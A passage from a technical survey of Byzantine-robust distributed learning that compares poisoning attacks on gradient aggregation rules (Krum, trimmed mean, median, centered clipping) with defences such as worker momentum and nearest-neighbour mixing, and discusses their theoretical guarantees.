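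The attack designed for Krum also works against Bulyan, raising its error from 14 to 36 per cent when the attacker has limited knowledge and to 38 per cent with full knowledge. But an attack can have little or no effect if the attacker guesses the server's rule wrongly. The attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, and the one designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12 to 15 per cent.

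Proofs show that the error of the trimmed mean and the median shrinks at the best possible rate as the workers gather more data. Fang and colleagues point out that these proofs ignore constant factors, so an error a hundred times larger would satisfy the same rate. One of their tests, logistic regression on 6,000 MNIST images distributed at random, is close to the setting of the proofs. An attacker who saw only its own data still raised the trimmed mean's error from 12 to 27 per cent and the median's from 13 to 19. Plain averaging did worse than both, going from 10 to 54 per cent, as expected when a fifth of the workers send values three to four σ from the mean and so shift the average by about 0.7σ.

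### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker who does not know the server's rule can instead make its vector look no more unusual than an honest one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, write the Byzantine vector as

(average of the honest vectors) + γ · p

where p is a fixed direction and γ its size. They try three directions: against the honest average, against the sign of each of its entries, and along the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. The attacker wants the server's output to be as far as possible from the honest average, and searches for the largest γ that meets one of two limits:

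- **Min-Max:** the vector's distance to the furthest honest vector must not exceed the largest distance between two honest vectors.
- **Min-Sum:** the sum of its squared distances to the honest vectors must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest vector.

With equal, independent noise, both limits allow an error of about √d·σ, equivalent to σ in every coordinate. The noise in real updates is less even, and a single distant pair of honest workers can loosen the Min-Max limit considerably. Min-Sum is stricter, so its vectors stay closer to the average and get past Krum more easily.

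An attacker that knows the aggregation rule can test its vectors against the rule itself instead of using these limits. Against Krum, it looks for the largest γ at which Krum still selects the malicious vector. Against Bulyan, it requires all Byzantine vectors to enter the selection set. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr both raise and lower γ during the search, whereas Fang and colleagues stop at the first λ for which Krum selects the malicious vector, which may be little more than half the largest λ that would work.

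The table below gives results for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10 by 50 workers holding similar data, ten of them Byzantine. The attackers did not see the honest updates. Only the Fang and rule-specific attacks used knowledge of the rule. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang | Rule-specific γ | Small shift | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
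|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

The rule-specific attack reduces Krum's accuracy to that of random guessing, even with 5 per cent Byzantine workers. Hiding the rule helps the server little in the other rows, because Min-Max or Min-Sum comes within about seven points of the rule-specific attack or exceeds it.

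Part of the advantage over the small shift comes from using a longer vector. On CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also use the standard deviations as the direction, with the opposite sign. They calculate the small shift's z from the number of workers, which gives 0.25 or 0.47 for ten Byzantine workers among 50, depending on the version of the formula. Baruch and colleagues, however, had set z to 1 by hand. With z = 1, the small shift would be about as long as the Min-Max vector under idealized noise.

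The best attack direction varies with the task. On MNIST with Krum, moving against the honest average raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while moving against the signs lowered it by 24.1. The attacker can find the best direction beforehand by simulating a small training group with its own data, because the directions ranked the same there as in the full system. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each worker holds one person's characters, seeing the honest updates mattered much more. The rule-specific attack on Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points with access to those updates and by 2.9 without it.

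### The attack families compared

The last column lists the robust rules under which the attack seriously reduced accuracy in at least one experiment described so far.

| Attack | Direction of the error | Size limit | Knowledge needed | Rules defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-coordinate spike | One parameter | Largest value the rule still selects | The rule and the honest average, which the attacker can estimate | Krum, GeoMed, and Brute at high learning rates |
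| Small shift | Every parameter, in proportion to its σ | z·σ in each parameter | Honest average and σ, which the attacker can estimate | Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean, median |
| Inner product manipulation | Against the honest average | Small c for Krum, any positive c for the median | Honest average | Krum, median |
| Fang | Against each parameter's change | Krum's selection, or just beyond the honest extremes | The rule; own data suffice | Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean, median |
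| Min-Max and Min-Sum | The most harmful of three | Distances among honest vectors | Own data suffice | Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean, median |

A single successful attack in this table refutes the claim that the rule is safe in practice under the tested conditions. Withstanding an attack is much weaker evidence of safety, as Krum shows. It withstood a reversed gradient scaled to a great length when Blanchard and colleagues tested it, but failed when Xie and colleagues used a short vector in the same direction.

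A fixed list of attacks can also mislead because the same attack varies in strength from one study to the next. Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy on MNIST by 8 points in their test, where the attacker had limited knowledge. It lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's test, which used a different network and similar data on all workers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attack, tailored to the trimmed mean, lowered accuracy by 10.6 points in the same setting, so an operator who had seen only the 1.7-point result might have wrongly considered the rule safe.

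Fang and colleagues also proposed a defence that leaves out each update in turn, measures the effect on a small validation set and rejects the most harmful updates. Combined with the trimmed mean, it completely stopped their attack on that rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then defeated a version of this defence by having 20 per cent of workers send identical, enormous vectors. Leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, because the trimmed mean discards the remaining copies, so the measured effects do not reveal which updates to reject. Their version apparently averages the updates that pass, while the original applies the robust rule again, which should remove enormous values. Their result therefore shows that the check fails on its own, but not that the original combination does.

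An attack designed against a particular defence is a more demanding test of it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built one against their own divide-and-conquer rule, and it did more damage than any of the general attacks in all four settings where the workers had similar data.

Researchers have since begun to tune the older attacks as well. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues used fixed strengths of c = 0.1 for the reversed vector and one standard deviation for the shift. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) searches for the strength of both attacks, although its tests still use MNIST. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) uses ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, and adds a language task in which two of the nine workers are Byzantine.

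*Byzantine-Robust Muon* includes a ResNet-18 test that corrects a weakness in many earlier experiments. Those experiments replaced honest workers with Byzantine ones, so the drop in accuracy combined the effect of false updates with the effect of losing useful data. This test keeps the same 20 honest workers in every run and adds five messages. In the runs without an attack, these messages are copies of the honest average, so any difference in accuracy comes from what the attacker sends.

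## Small errors that accumulate over training rounds: momentum and clipping

Attacks that get past robust rules add only a small error in each round, so the damage depends on how these errors combine over training. Suppose the server's output for one parameter has random noise with standard deviation σ, and Byzantine workers shift it by 0.1σ in the same direction each round. Over T rounds, the shifts add up to 0.1·T·σ, while the noise largely cancels and adds up to only about √T·σ.

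| Rounds | Accumulated shift | Typical accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 1σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 10σ |
| 10,000 | 1,000σ | 100σ |

The true gradient opposes this drift. For a quadratic loss with curvature μ, a constant shift b moves the model until the gradient offsets it, at a distance b/μ from the minimum. The loss there is b²/(2μ) above its lowest value, so the same shift does more harm where the loss function is flatter.

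In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Kerem Özfatura, Emre Özfatura, Alptekin Küpçü and Deniz Gündüz tested whether the small-shift attack depends on errors accumulating over rounds. They measured the cosine similarity between the attack's errors in consecutive rounds, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.94 over 6,250 rounds, because the attacker scales its shifts to the parameters' standard deviations, which change slowly. When they reversed the sign of the shift in every other round but kept its size, a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally.

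### Failures without an attacker

An aggregation rule can produce a steady error of this kind by itself, as the median does when the noise is skewed. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi prove that such an error can keep training from reaching the optimum. They show that the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum each fail to converge on some simple convex problems where plain averaging succeeds, even when all workers are honest, however many there are.

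They also found the problem in a practical test on MNIST, which they made unbalanced so that each digit was half as common as the one before. Each of 16 honest workers computed its gradients from one image at a time. Images of the same digit give similar gradients, so the median, the geometric median and Krum stayed close to the gradients for the two most common digits and treated the rest as outliers. Accuracy stopped at 75 per cent, the share of those two digits in the data, because the models had not learned the other eight.

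The trimmed mean had no such limit, but it may have been a plain average in this test, because the paper sets the share it trims to the Byzantine fraction, which was zero. The test also used batches of one image, which is an extreme case. Larger batches mix common and rare digits, making the updates more symmetrical. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the older rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, but they expect trouble with unbalanced data and language tasks, where a few examples produce very large gradients.

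### Why a server without memory cannot converge

Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean use only the current round's vectors and ignore who sent them, so shuffling the vectors among the workers in every round leaves their results unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues call such methods permutation-invariant and prove that an attacker can keep any such method away from the optimum, even on a bowl-shaped problem with one parameter.

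The proof compares two situations. In the first, all workers are honest, and each sends μx − σ/√p with a small probability p and μx otherwise, so the average gradient is μx − σ√p and the minimum lies at x = σ√p/μ. In the second, honest workers always send μx, and the minimum lies at x = 0. Byzantine workers send the rare value μx − σ/√p, and the number who send it follows the same distribution as in the first situation.

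With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the proof sets p to ε/6, or 2/51. On average, two workers per round then send a value about 5σ below the others. The attacker would need more than 12 such values in fewer than one round in ten million, so the server almost always receives the same numbers in both situations. Discarding the rare values is wrong in the first situation, where they carry real information like the gradients of a rare digit, and trusting them is wrong in the second, where the attacker sends them. The two minima are 0.2σ/μ apart, so the server must miss one of them by at least 0.1σ/μ.

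The two situations differ only in which workers send the rare values. In the first, they come from any of the 51 workers, and in the second, they always come from the same 12. A server that kept records of each worker's values would detect this difference within a few dozen rounds.

Under the theorem, the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order ε·σ²/μ, however long training lasts. The theorem requires at least 4·(1 + ln T) Byzantine workers, or 41 for 10,000 rounds, but this requirement comes from a rough probability estimate, and the example above works with 12. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lasting error that grows without limit only as the curvature μ approaches zero, although they describe the result as divergence. Larger batches reduce the error because they reduce σ.

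Memory helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. Chen and colleagues' model lets the attacker take over a different set of workers in each round, so even perfect records would not distinguish the two situations. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore assume a fixed set and suggest registering participants in advance, so that a Byzantine worker cannot rejoin under another name.

A defence that excludes workers based on their past updates can act too late. One such defence, from *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, recovered full accuracy against the small shift. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it with ten workers, four of which were Byzantine and sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. The server applied these vectors once before excluding the workers that sent them, and the model never recovered.

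### Worker momentum

Worker momentum brings history into the updates themselves, so the server needs no records. Each honest worker i sends

mᵢ,ₜ = β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gᵢ,ₜ

where gᵢ,ₜ is its latest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1−β)·βᵏ in this running average. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is

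(1−β)² / (1−β²) = (1−β)/(1+β)

| β | Variance left | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1σ |
| 0.9 | 1/19 | 0.23σ |
| 0.99 | 1/199 | 0.07σ |

Momentum narrows the spread of the honest updates, so an attacker hiding within that spread has to shrink its shift in the same proportion, to 7 per cent of its former size at β = 0.99. The model's random drift over a long run hardly changes, because momentum spreads each gradient's contribution over many rounds without reducing its total. The attacker's accumulated shift therefore takes longer to match the accumulated noise, about 200 rounds at β = 0.99, compared with one round for a shift of one standard deviation without momentum.

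A fixed β therefore slows the attack without stopping it. In the convergence proof, β is closer to 1 for longer training runs, and the steps are correspondingly smaller. Smaller steps matter because momentum includes gradients computed at earlier parameters, so it lags behind the true gradient if the parameters change quickly.

The workers must compute the momentum before the server aggregates. If the server averages its own outputs over time instead, its aggregation rule still receives noisy gradients, and the averaging does not reduce a shift that is the same in every round.

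Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with any rule whose expected squared bias is at most c·ε·ρ². Here c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. They show that no rule can do better than the order of ε·ρ², which leaves lowering ρ as the way to a smaller error. Their theorem assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate as the parameters move, and that honest estimates are unbiased with bounded variance. With c treated as a constant, the average squared gradient length over T rounds is then of the order

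√d·σ · √( (1/n + ε) / T )

This goes to zero as T grows, and unlike Krum's 2017 theorem, the result requires no condition on the ratio of noise to gradient. According to the formula, training with 12 Byzantine workers among 51 takes 13 times as many rounds as training with none, and adding workers hardly helps if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. A refinement that also corrects for the movement of the parameters improves the dependence on T from 1/√T to 1/T^(2/3).

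Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the argument to the older rules. Their criterion, resilient averaging, takes any n vectors and any group of n−f of them. The distance between the rule's output and the group's average must be at most λ times the largest distance between two members of the group. For a large model with 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, their formulas give these values:

| Rule | λ |
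|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.31 |
| MDA | 0.62 |
| Geometric median | 2.1 |
| Variant of Krum | 2.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.2 |

With worker momentum and small enough steps, they prove that all these rules converge as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. The honest momentums move closer together during training, which tightens the limit on the attacker's influence. This is consistent with the failures without attackers, because those concern single noisy gradients. When the honest vectors nearly coincide, their median is close to their mean.

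The coefficient λ describes the worst case and predicts performance poorly. The trimmed mean ranks behind Krum on λ, although Krum lost more accuracy under the small shift and in most of Fang and colleagues' tests. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with four attacks, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that training did best with both momentum and resilient averaging, and did poorly under some attacks with only one of them. This agrees with earlier momentum experiments by El Mhamdi and colleagues, who did not provide a convergence theorem.

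### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new aggregation rule, centered clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, normally its output from the previous round, and computes

new v = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is the vector from worker i. If a vector lies within the radius τ of v, it counts in full. The rule shortens a more distant one to length τ, so no worker can move the result by more than τ/n.

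In the five-update example from the first section, the honest average is (1.5, 1.75) and Byzantine worker E sends (9, 8). With v = (1.5, 1.5) and τ = 2, centered clipping shortens only E's vector and gives about (1.80, 1.96), while plain averaging gives (3, 3). If E sent (900, 800) instead, the result would move by less than 0.02. Because centered clipping never discards an update, the model trained with it also learned the rare digits in the unbalanced MNIST test. Its running time grows with n, while Krum's grows with n².

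The guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. It covers Byzantine fractions only up to 10 per cent, and its constant c is 4,000, which the paper leaves unoptimized. With that constant, the convergence rate gives numbers far too large to predict anything. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the server must know the variance of the gradients to set τ and needs a starting point whose error it can bound.

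In the paper's main experiments, 25 workers trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32. Without momentum, the small shift significantly reduced accuracy under every robust rule, including centered clipping. Momentum improved most results, and centered clipping with momentum was nearly as accurate as training without an attack. The main text lists five Byzantine workers for the small shift, but the appendix lists 11 and a z of about 1.06. The conference formula gives that z for 11 Byzantine workers and only 0.25 for five, so the attack's strength is uncertain by a factor of about four.

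### An attack through the previous aggregate

Özfatura and colleagues noticed that centered clipping measures distance from the previous aggregate, which an attacker can work out. The server sends every worker the new model, so a worker that knows the step size can recover that aggregate by dividing the change in the parameters by the step size.

Older attacks start from the current honest average instead. Seen from the clipping centre, such a vector consists of the step toward the honest average plus the attacker's error. Clipping shortens both parts, and what remains still pulls partly in the right direction. Özfatura and colleagues argue that much of centered clipping's apparent strength came from this mismatch. Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, removes it:

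1. The attacker mixes the previous aggregate (90 per cent) with the current honest average (10 per cent) to get a target direction.
2. It takes a vector of ones and removes the part that lies along this direction, leaving an error at right angles to it.
3. It scales the error to length 1 and adds it to the previous aggregate. All Byzantine workers send the result.

Clipping leaves the vector unchanged if τ is 1 and shortens it if τ is smaller, but the shortened vector is still entirely error. Clipping depends only on length, so it treats harmful and useful directions alike. Successive aggregates are similar, especially with momentum, so the error points in nearly the same direction every round. This error also enters the aggregate, which becomes the clipping centre for the next round.

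A small clipping radius τ doesn't prevent this build-up. Suppose honest vectors lie a typical distance R from their average and τ is much smaller than R. Each clipped honest vector is then mostly noise, and only a small part of it pulls the centre back toward the honest average. Every Byzantine vector pushes the centre away with its full length τ. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and the noise is evenly spread, the two forces balance when the centre is about R/4 from the honest average. The radius cancels out of this balance, so reducing it only slows the drift.

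The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when five of the 25 workers are Byzantine and all workers have similar data. The three figures in each cell are for β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99.

| Rule | Small shift | Relocated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 41 / 72 / 80% | 20 / 40 / 65% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 37 / 80 / 85% | 23 / 46 / 49% |
| Geometric median | 32 / 32 / 72% | 38 / 43 / 53% |
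| Trimmed mean | 50 / 72 / 83% | 61 / 62 / 66% |

Momentum of 0.99 recovers most of the accuracy lost to the small shift under all four settings. It helps much less against the relocated attack, and centered clipping with τ = 1 loses more than a third of its accuracy compared with the small shift. The corresponding drop is from 59 to 19 per cent on CIFAR-100 but only from 91 to 84 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, so much of the weakness is again not visible on an easy task.

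With one Byzantine worker among 25, the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60 per cent when the server clipped at τ = 1 and the workers used no momentum. Four other attacks left accuracy at 86 or 87 per cent. When the workers used momentum with β = 0.9, the attack had little effect, and accuracy was 85 per cent. The attack remained effective when the attacker used only the previous aggregate, so it doesn't depend on seeing honest updates.

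Checking each vector's direction against the previous aggregate would not obviously help, because the honest workers would look like the outliers. At τ = 0.1, the Byzantine vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.94 with the previous aggregate, compared with 0 to 0.3 for the honest ones.

The proposed repair, sequential centered clipping, changes the reference point during the round. The server sorts the workers by their cosine similarity to the previous aggregate and divides them into clusters. It then forms small groups by randomly drawing one worker from each cluster. It clips the first group's average around the previous aggregate, uses the result as the reference for the second group, and so on. The attacker can't predict the later reference points because it doesn't know the groups. With β = 0.9, Özfatura and colleagues report accuracy near that of training without an attack under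 all the attacks they tried.

The paper tests the repair against attacks that do not adapt to it, a weakness the original Bulyan tests share. The first group still uses a reference the attacker knows. In the algorithm as written, the reference also moves all the way to a group's average whenever that average is within τ of it, so the last few groups can largely determine the output. An attacker might exploit this by placing its vectors so that several Byzantine workers land in one group, which the paper acknowledges can happen under the small shift.

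### What momentum leaves in place

Momentum averages each worker's gradients over time, so it reduces noise that changes from round to round. If workers hold different data, each worker's momentum settles near the gradient for its own data, and the differences between these gradients remain. Suppose sampling noise has length 10 and the differences between workers' true gradients have length 1. At β = 0.99, the noise falls to 0.7 and the total spread falls from about 10 to 1.2. Raising β further cannot bring the spread below 1, so an attacker can still hide within it.

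Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, prove a bound that separates the effect of sampling noise from the effect of differences between honest workers. Let ζ² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their mean. With high probability, the average squared gradient length over T rounds is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a term of the order c·ε·ζ². Sampling noise appears only in the first term. The second term does not shrink with longer training, and it matches a known lower bound.

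This result needs momentum but no clipping. Islamov and colleagues use clipping for differential privacy. Each worker clips the difference between its momentum and a running estimate of that momentum, and a second momentum keeps the privacy noise from building up. Earlier proofs that covered both privacy and Byzantine workers often assumed that gradients have bounded length, which fails even for a simple quadratic loss. Their proof drops this assumption but requires sampling noise with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, which is stricter than the bounded variance that Karimireddy and colleagues assume.

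With privacy noise the bound is much weaker. One term grows with √(ε·d) and with the strength of the privacy guarantee, and another doesn't shrink as T grows, even if all workers hold the same data. The experiments are also mild. They use MNIST, and the attacks are label flipping and a reversed average scaled up ten times, which is easier to reject than a short one.

Özfatura and colleagues' tests show how much unequal data can matter. The figures below are for the small shift on CIFAR-10, with centered clipping at τ = 1 and β = 0.99. In the last column, workers differ in both their mix of image classes and their amount of data.

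| Byzantine workers out of 25 | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, unequal data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 3 | 86% | 81% |
| 7 | 80% | 31% |

Unequal data alone reduces this rule's performance only slightly, as the first row shows. Performance drops more when more workers are Byzantine, because the attacker scales its shift to the spread of the honest updates, and momentum removes only the part of that spread that comes from sampling.

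## What current guarantees promise, and the cost of unequal data

Newer proofs measure an attacker's influence against the spread of the honest updates. Many of them use a definition from *Fixing by Mixing* called (f, κ)-robustness. Take any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, pick any group S of n−f of them, and let x̄ be that group's average. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every such choice,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n−f)) · Σᵢ∈S ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

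If S is the group of honest workers, the left side is the squared bias and the right side is κ times the honest variance. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. Unlike Krum's 2017 condition, this definition requires no assumptions about the length of the gradient or the distribution of the noise.

### The smallest possible κ

Suppose 39 of 51 workers send 0, the other 12 send 1, and f is 12. The 39 may be the honest group, in which case their variance is zero and the rule has to output 0. But the honest group may also consist of the 12 workers that sent 1 and 27 of those that sent 0. Its average is then 12/39, or 0.31, and its variance is 0.213. The output of 0 has a squared bias of 0.095, which is 0.44 times that variance, so κ must be at least 0.44. In general, no rule has a κ below f/(n−2f).

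Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use κ* for the smallest κ at which a rule meets the definition. They prove bounds on κ* for Krum and, for the first time, for Multi-Krum. The table shows these bounds for n = 51 and f = 12, with Multi-Krum averaging the 39 lowest-scoring vectors.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | f/(n−2f) = 0.44 | – |
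| Krum | (n−1)/(n−2f+1) = 1.79 | (1+√2)² · (n−f)/(n−2f) = 8.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 4f/(n−2f) = 1.78 | 5.35 |

The Krum formula on the left is for odd n. Multi-Krum's upper bound is

(n−f)/(n−2f) · ( (√(n−2f) + √(2f))/√(n−f) + f/(n−f) )²

Krum's upper bound has a short proof. Here a vector's score is its average squared distance to the n−f nearest vectors, counting itself, which is one neighbour more than in the 2017 version. Within any group, the average squared distance between two members is twice the variance, so the honest vectors' scores average at most twice the honest variance. Krum picks the vector with the lowest score, so its choice scores no higher. At least 27 of that vector's 39 neighbours must be honest, so a vector close to its neighbours is also close to many honest ones. In the 2017 convergence condition, this bound would raise the permitted noise from 4.3 per cent of the gradient's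 length to about 35 per cent.

Bareilles and colleagues point out that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, and its upper bound is lower. But at this size the ranges for the two rules overlap almost entirely, so the theory doesn't settle which is more robust in the worst case. The formulas also show no gain from averaging fewer than 27 vectors.

### Small shifts fit inside the guarantee

With equal noise in every coordinate, the honest variance is about d·σ². The guarantee then limits the length of the error to

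√κ · √d · σ

An error of √κ·σ in every coordinate has this length. With 12 Byzantine workers among 51, the error per coordinate is 0.67σ at the lower limit on κ, 2.9σ at Krum's upper bound, and 2.3σ at Multi-Krum's.

In Baruch and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, shifting every update by 0.5σ more than halved accuracy. Their attack on the trimmed mean also moved the output by an estimated 0.5σ, and reduced accuracy by 45 per cent. With about ten Byzantine workers among 51, as in that test, the lower limit on κ corresponds to an error of 0.57σ, which the definition must allow for any rule. Even a rule with the best possible κ could therefore let through an error that more than halves accuracy without breaking its guarantee.

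*Fixing by Mixing* removed the number of parameters, d, from the robustness coefficients of the coordinate-wise rules, but the guarantee still depends on d through the honest variance. With a million parameters, an error of 0.67σ in each coordinate gives an error vector of length 667σ, and the definition would also allow all of that error to fall on one parameter.

A guarantee can allow more error than an attacker can cause. The lower limit comes from updates that take only two values. With Gaussian noise, a rule whose bound depends on the largest variance in any one direction can do much better.

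Momentum also helps, because it lowers σ. For worker momentum with suitable step sizes, *Fixing by Mixing* proves a bound of the same form as Islamov and colleagues' bound. The part due to sampling noise shrinks with longer training, but 36·κ·G² remains, where G² limits how far the honest workers' true gradients differ (written ζ² earlier). The original small-shift runs did not use worker momentum, so they don't contradict this theorem.

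### When honest workers disagree

The 12 workers that sent 1 in the earlier example might be attackers or honest phones whose owners write in a different language. The server receives the same numbers either way. Keeping records of past rounds exposes an attacker who imitates random noise, but it doesn't help here because an honest worker with unusual data sends unusual updates every round.

Therefore, if G² is the only limit on how much honest workers differ, no method can guarantee a squared gradient norm below the order of (f/n)·G². According to *Fixing by Mixing*, robust gradient descent with full gradients guarantees an upper bound of 4·κ·G² on the same quantity.

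Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that a fixed G often doesn't exist. Take two honest workers who fit a line through the origin with slope θ, one holding the point (1, 0) and the other the point (0, 1). Their gradients are θ and 0. The average squared distance from the mean gradient is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore use a weaker assumption, in which the disagreement may grow with the gradient g of the honest workers' average loss:

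average squared distance ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

In the line example, g is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 suffice. G measures the disagreement that remains at a solution, and B measures how fast the disagreement grows away from that solution.

Under this assumption, Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can offer any guarantee unless the Byzantine fraction is below 1/(2+B²). This threshold is called the breakdown point. Below it, the squared gradient that a method can guarantee is at least

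(1/4) · f/(n − (2+B²)·f) · G²

| B² | Breakdown point | Error floor with 12 of 51 workers Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.11·G² |
| 1 | 33% | 0.20·G² |
| 2 | 25% | 1.00·G² |
| 2.25 | 23.5% | No limit on the error |

The proof uses two groups of 12 workers with steep, bowl-shaped losses, and 27 workers with nearly flat losses. The two steep groups have minima far apart. One of these groups is Byzantine, and the server can't tell which. Honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones by more than three to one, but the flat workers contribute almost no gradient, so the honest steep group alone determines where the honest minimum lies. The server therefore has to guess which of two distant points is the honest minimum.

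Allouah and colleagues also prove that under robust gradient descent, the average squared gradient approaches at most κ·G²/(1 − κ·B²), provided κ·B² is below 1. For the smallest conceivable κ, both the breakdown point and the order of the error match the lower limits, but no rule is known to have that κ. With B = 1 and the κ proven for the trimmed mean, the bound holds for up to five Byzantine workers among 51, while the breakdown point would allow 16.

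Allouah and colleagues' main test of the breakdown point used ten honest workers, each holding images of a single MNIST digit, and up to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. Training failed under all four aggregation rules once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A B² of 2 would explain this, but they could only estimate B with a heuristic. The failure of four rules also doesn't prove that every other rule would fail at the same point.

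### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing is one way to handle disagreement among honest workers. It sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages, so that each input to the rule represents more of the honest workers. Chen, Su and Xu combined a similar grouping with the geometric median in 2017.

Averaging inputs in buckets reduces the differences between honest inputs, but one Byzantine vector contaminates its bucket's average. If 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine, random buckets of two leave about 42 per cent of the averages contaminated, and buckets of three leave 56 per cent. Buckets therefore have to stay small, and an unlucky draw can give the attacker a majority even when the expected share of contaminated averages is below half.

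*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n−f nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the aggregation rule.

In the five-worker example from the first section, the honest workers sent (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the Byzantine worker sent (9, 8). After mixing, all four honest vectors become (1.5, 1.75), the exact honest average, and the Byzantine one becomes (3.5, 3.5). Krum or the median then returns the honest average. With the subtler attack, (2.5, 1.5), three or four of the mixed vectors equal (1.875, 1.375), depending on how the server breaks a tie, and Krum outputs that point. The error is 0.53, about half the error without mixing. Part of it remains because the honest worker at (1, 3) is further from the other honest workers than the attacker is, so most of the averages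 exclude it.

*Fixing by Mixing* tested both methods on MNIST with very unequal data. Four of 17 workers were Byzantine, the same share as 12 of 51, and the workers used momentum. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, based on the best accuracy in each run. Without an attack, ordinary training reached 98 per cent.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
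|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Bucketing with the geometric median beat mixing under three of the five attacks, with accuracies above 90 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 45 per cent or less under the other two, the small shift and the inner product manipulation from *Fall of Empires*. The attacker chooses the attack, so each method's lowest accuracy is the more relevant number. That minimum covers only five attacks, none designed specifically against mixing.

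The proof explains little of this success. Mixing changes a rule's coefficient κ to at most

8f/(n−f) · (κ+1)

This improves the bounds of rules such as Krum when n is large and the Byzantine fraction is small. Krum's bound improves only when fewer than about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. At the Byzantine fraction used in the experiment, the trimmed mean's bound worsens from 3.9 to 11.9, although the worst accuracy rose from 27 to 79 per cent. *Fixing by Mixing* acknowledges that its worst-case analysis does not capture this benefit for the trimmed mean and suggests that an average-case analysis might.

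Mixing also has to compare all pairs of vectors, so its running time grows with n²·d, like Krum's.

### Protection when nobody attacks, and wrong guesses about f

The server has to set f̂, the number of Byzantine workers to tolerate, without knowing the true number f. If f̂ is 12 and all 51 workers are honest, a group of 12 that disagrees with the rest still loses its influence. In the example with 39 zeros and 12 ones, the rule outputs 0, but the correct average is now 12/51, or about 0.24.

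Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that this worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of Byzantine workers a rule can tolerate. They find the same tension in the convergence rate of training, and their experiments support it. They show that κ is at least f̂/(n−f̂) when nobody attacks, and the trimmed mean reaches this bound exactly.

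Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend the result to any true number of attackers. As long as f̂ is at least f, κ cannot be below

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

The table converts this limit into a shift per coordinate, √κ·σ, for 51 workers with equal noise. This shift is the error the guarantee must allow.

| Server's setting f̂ | No attackers | 5 attackers | 12 attackers |
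|---|---|---|---|
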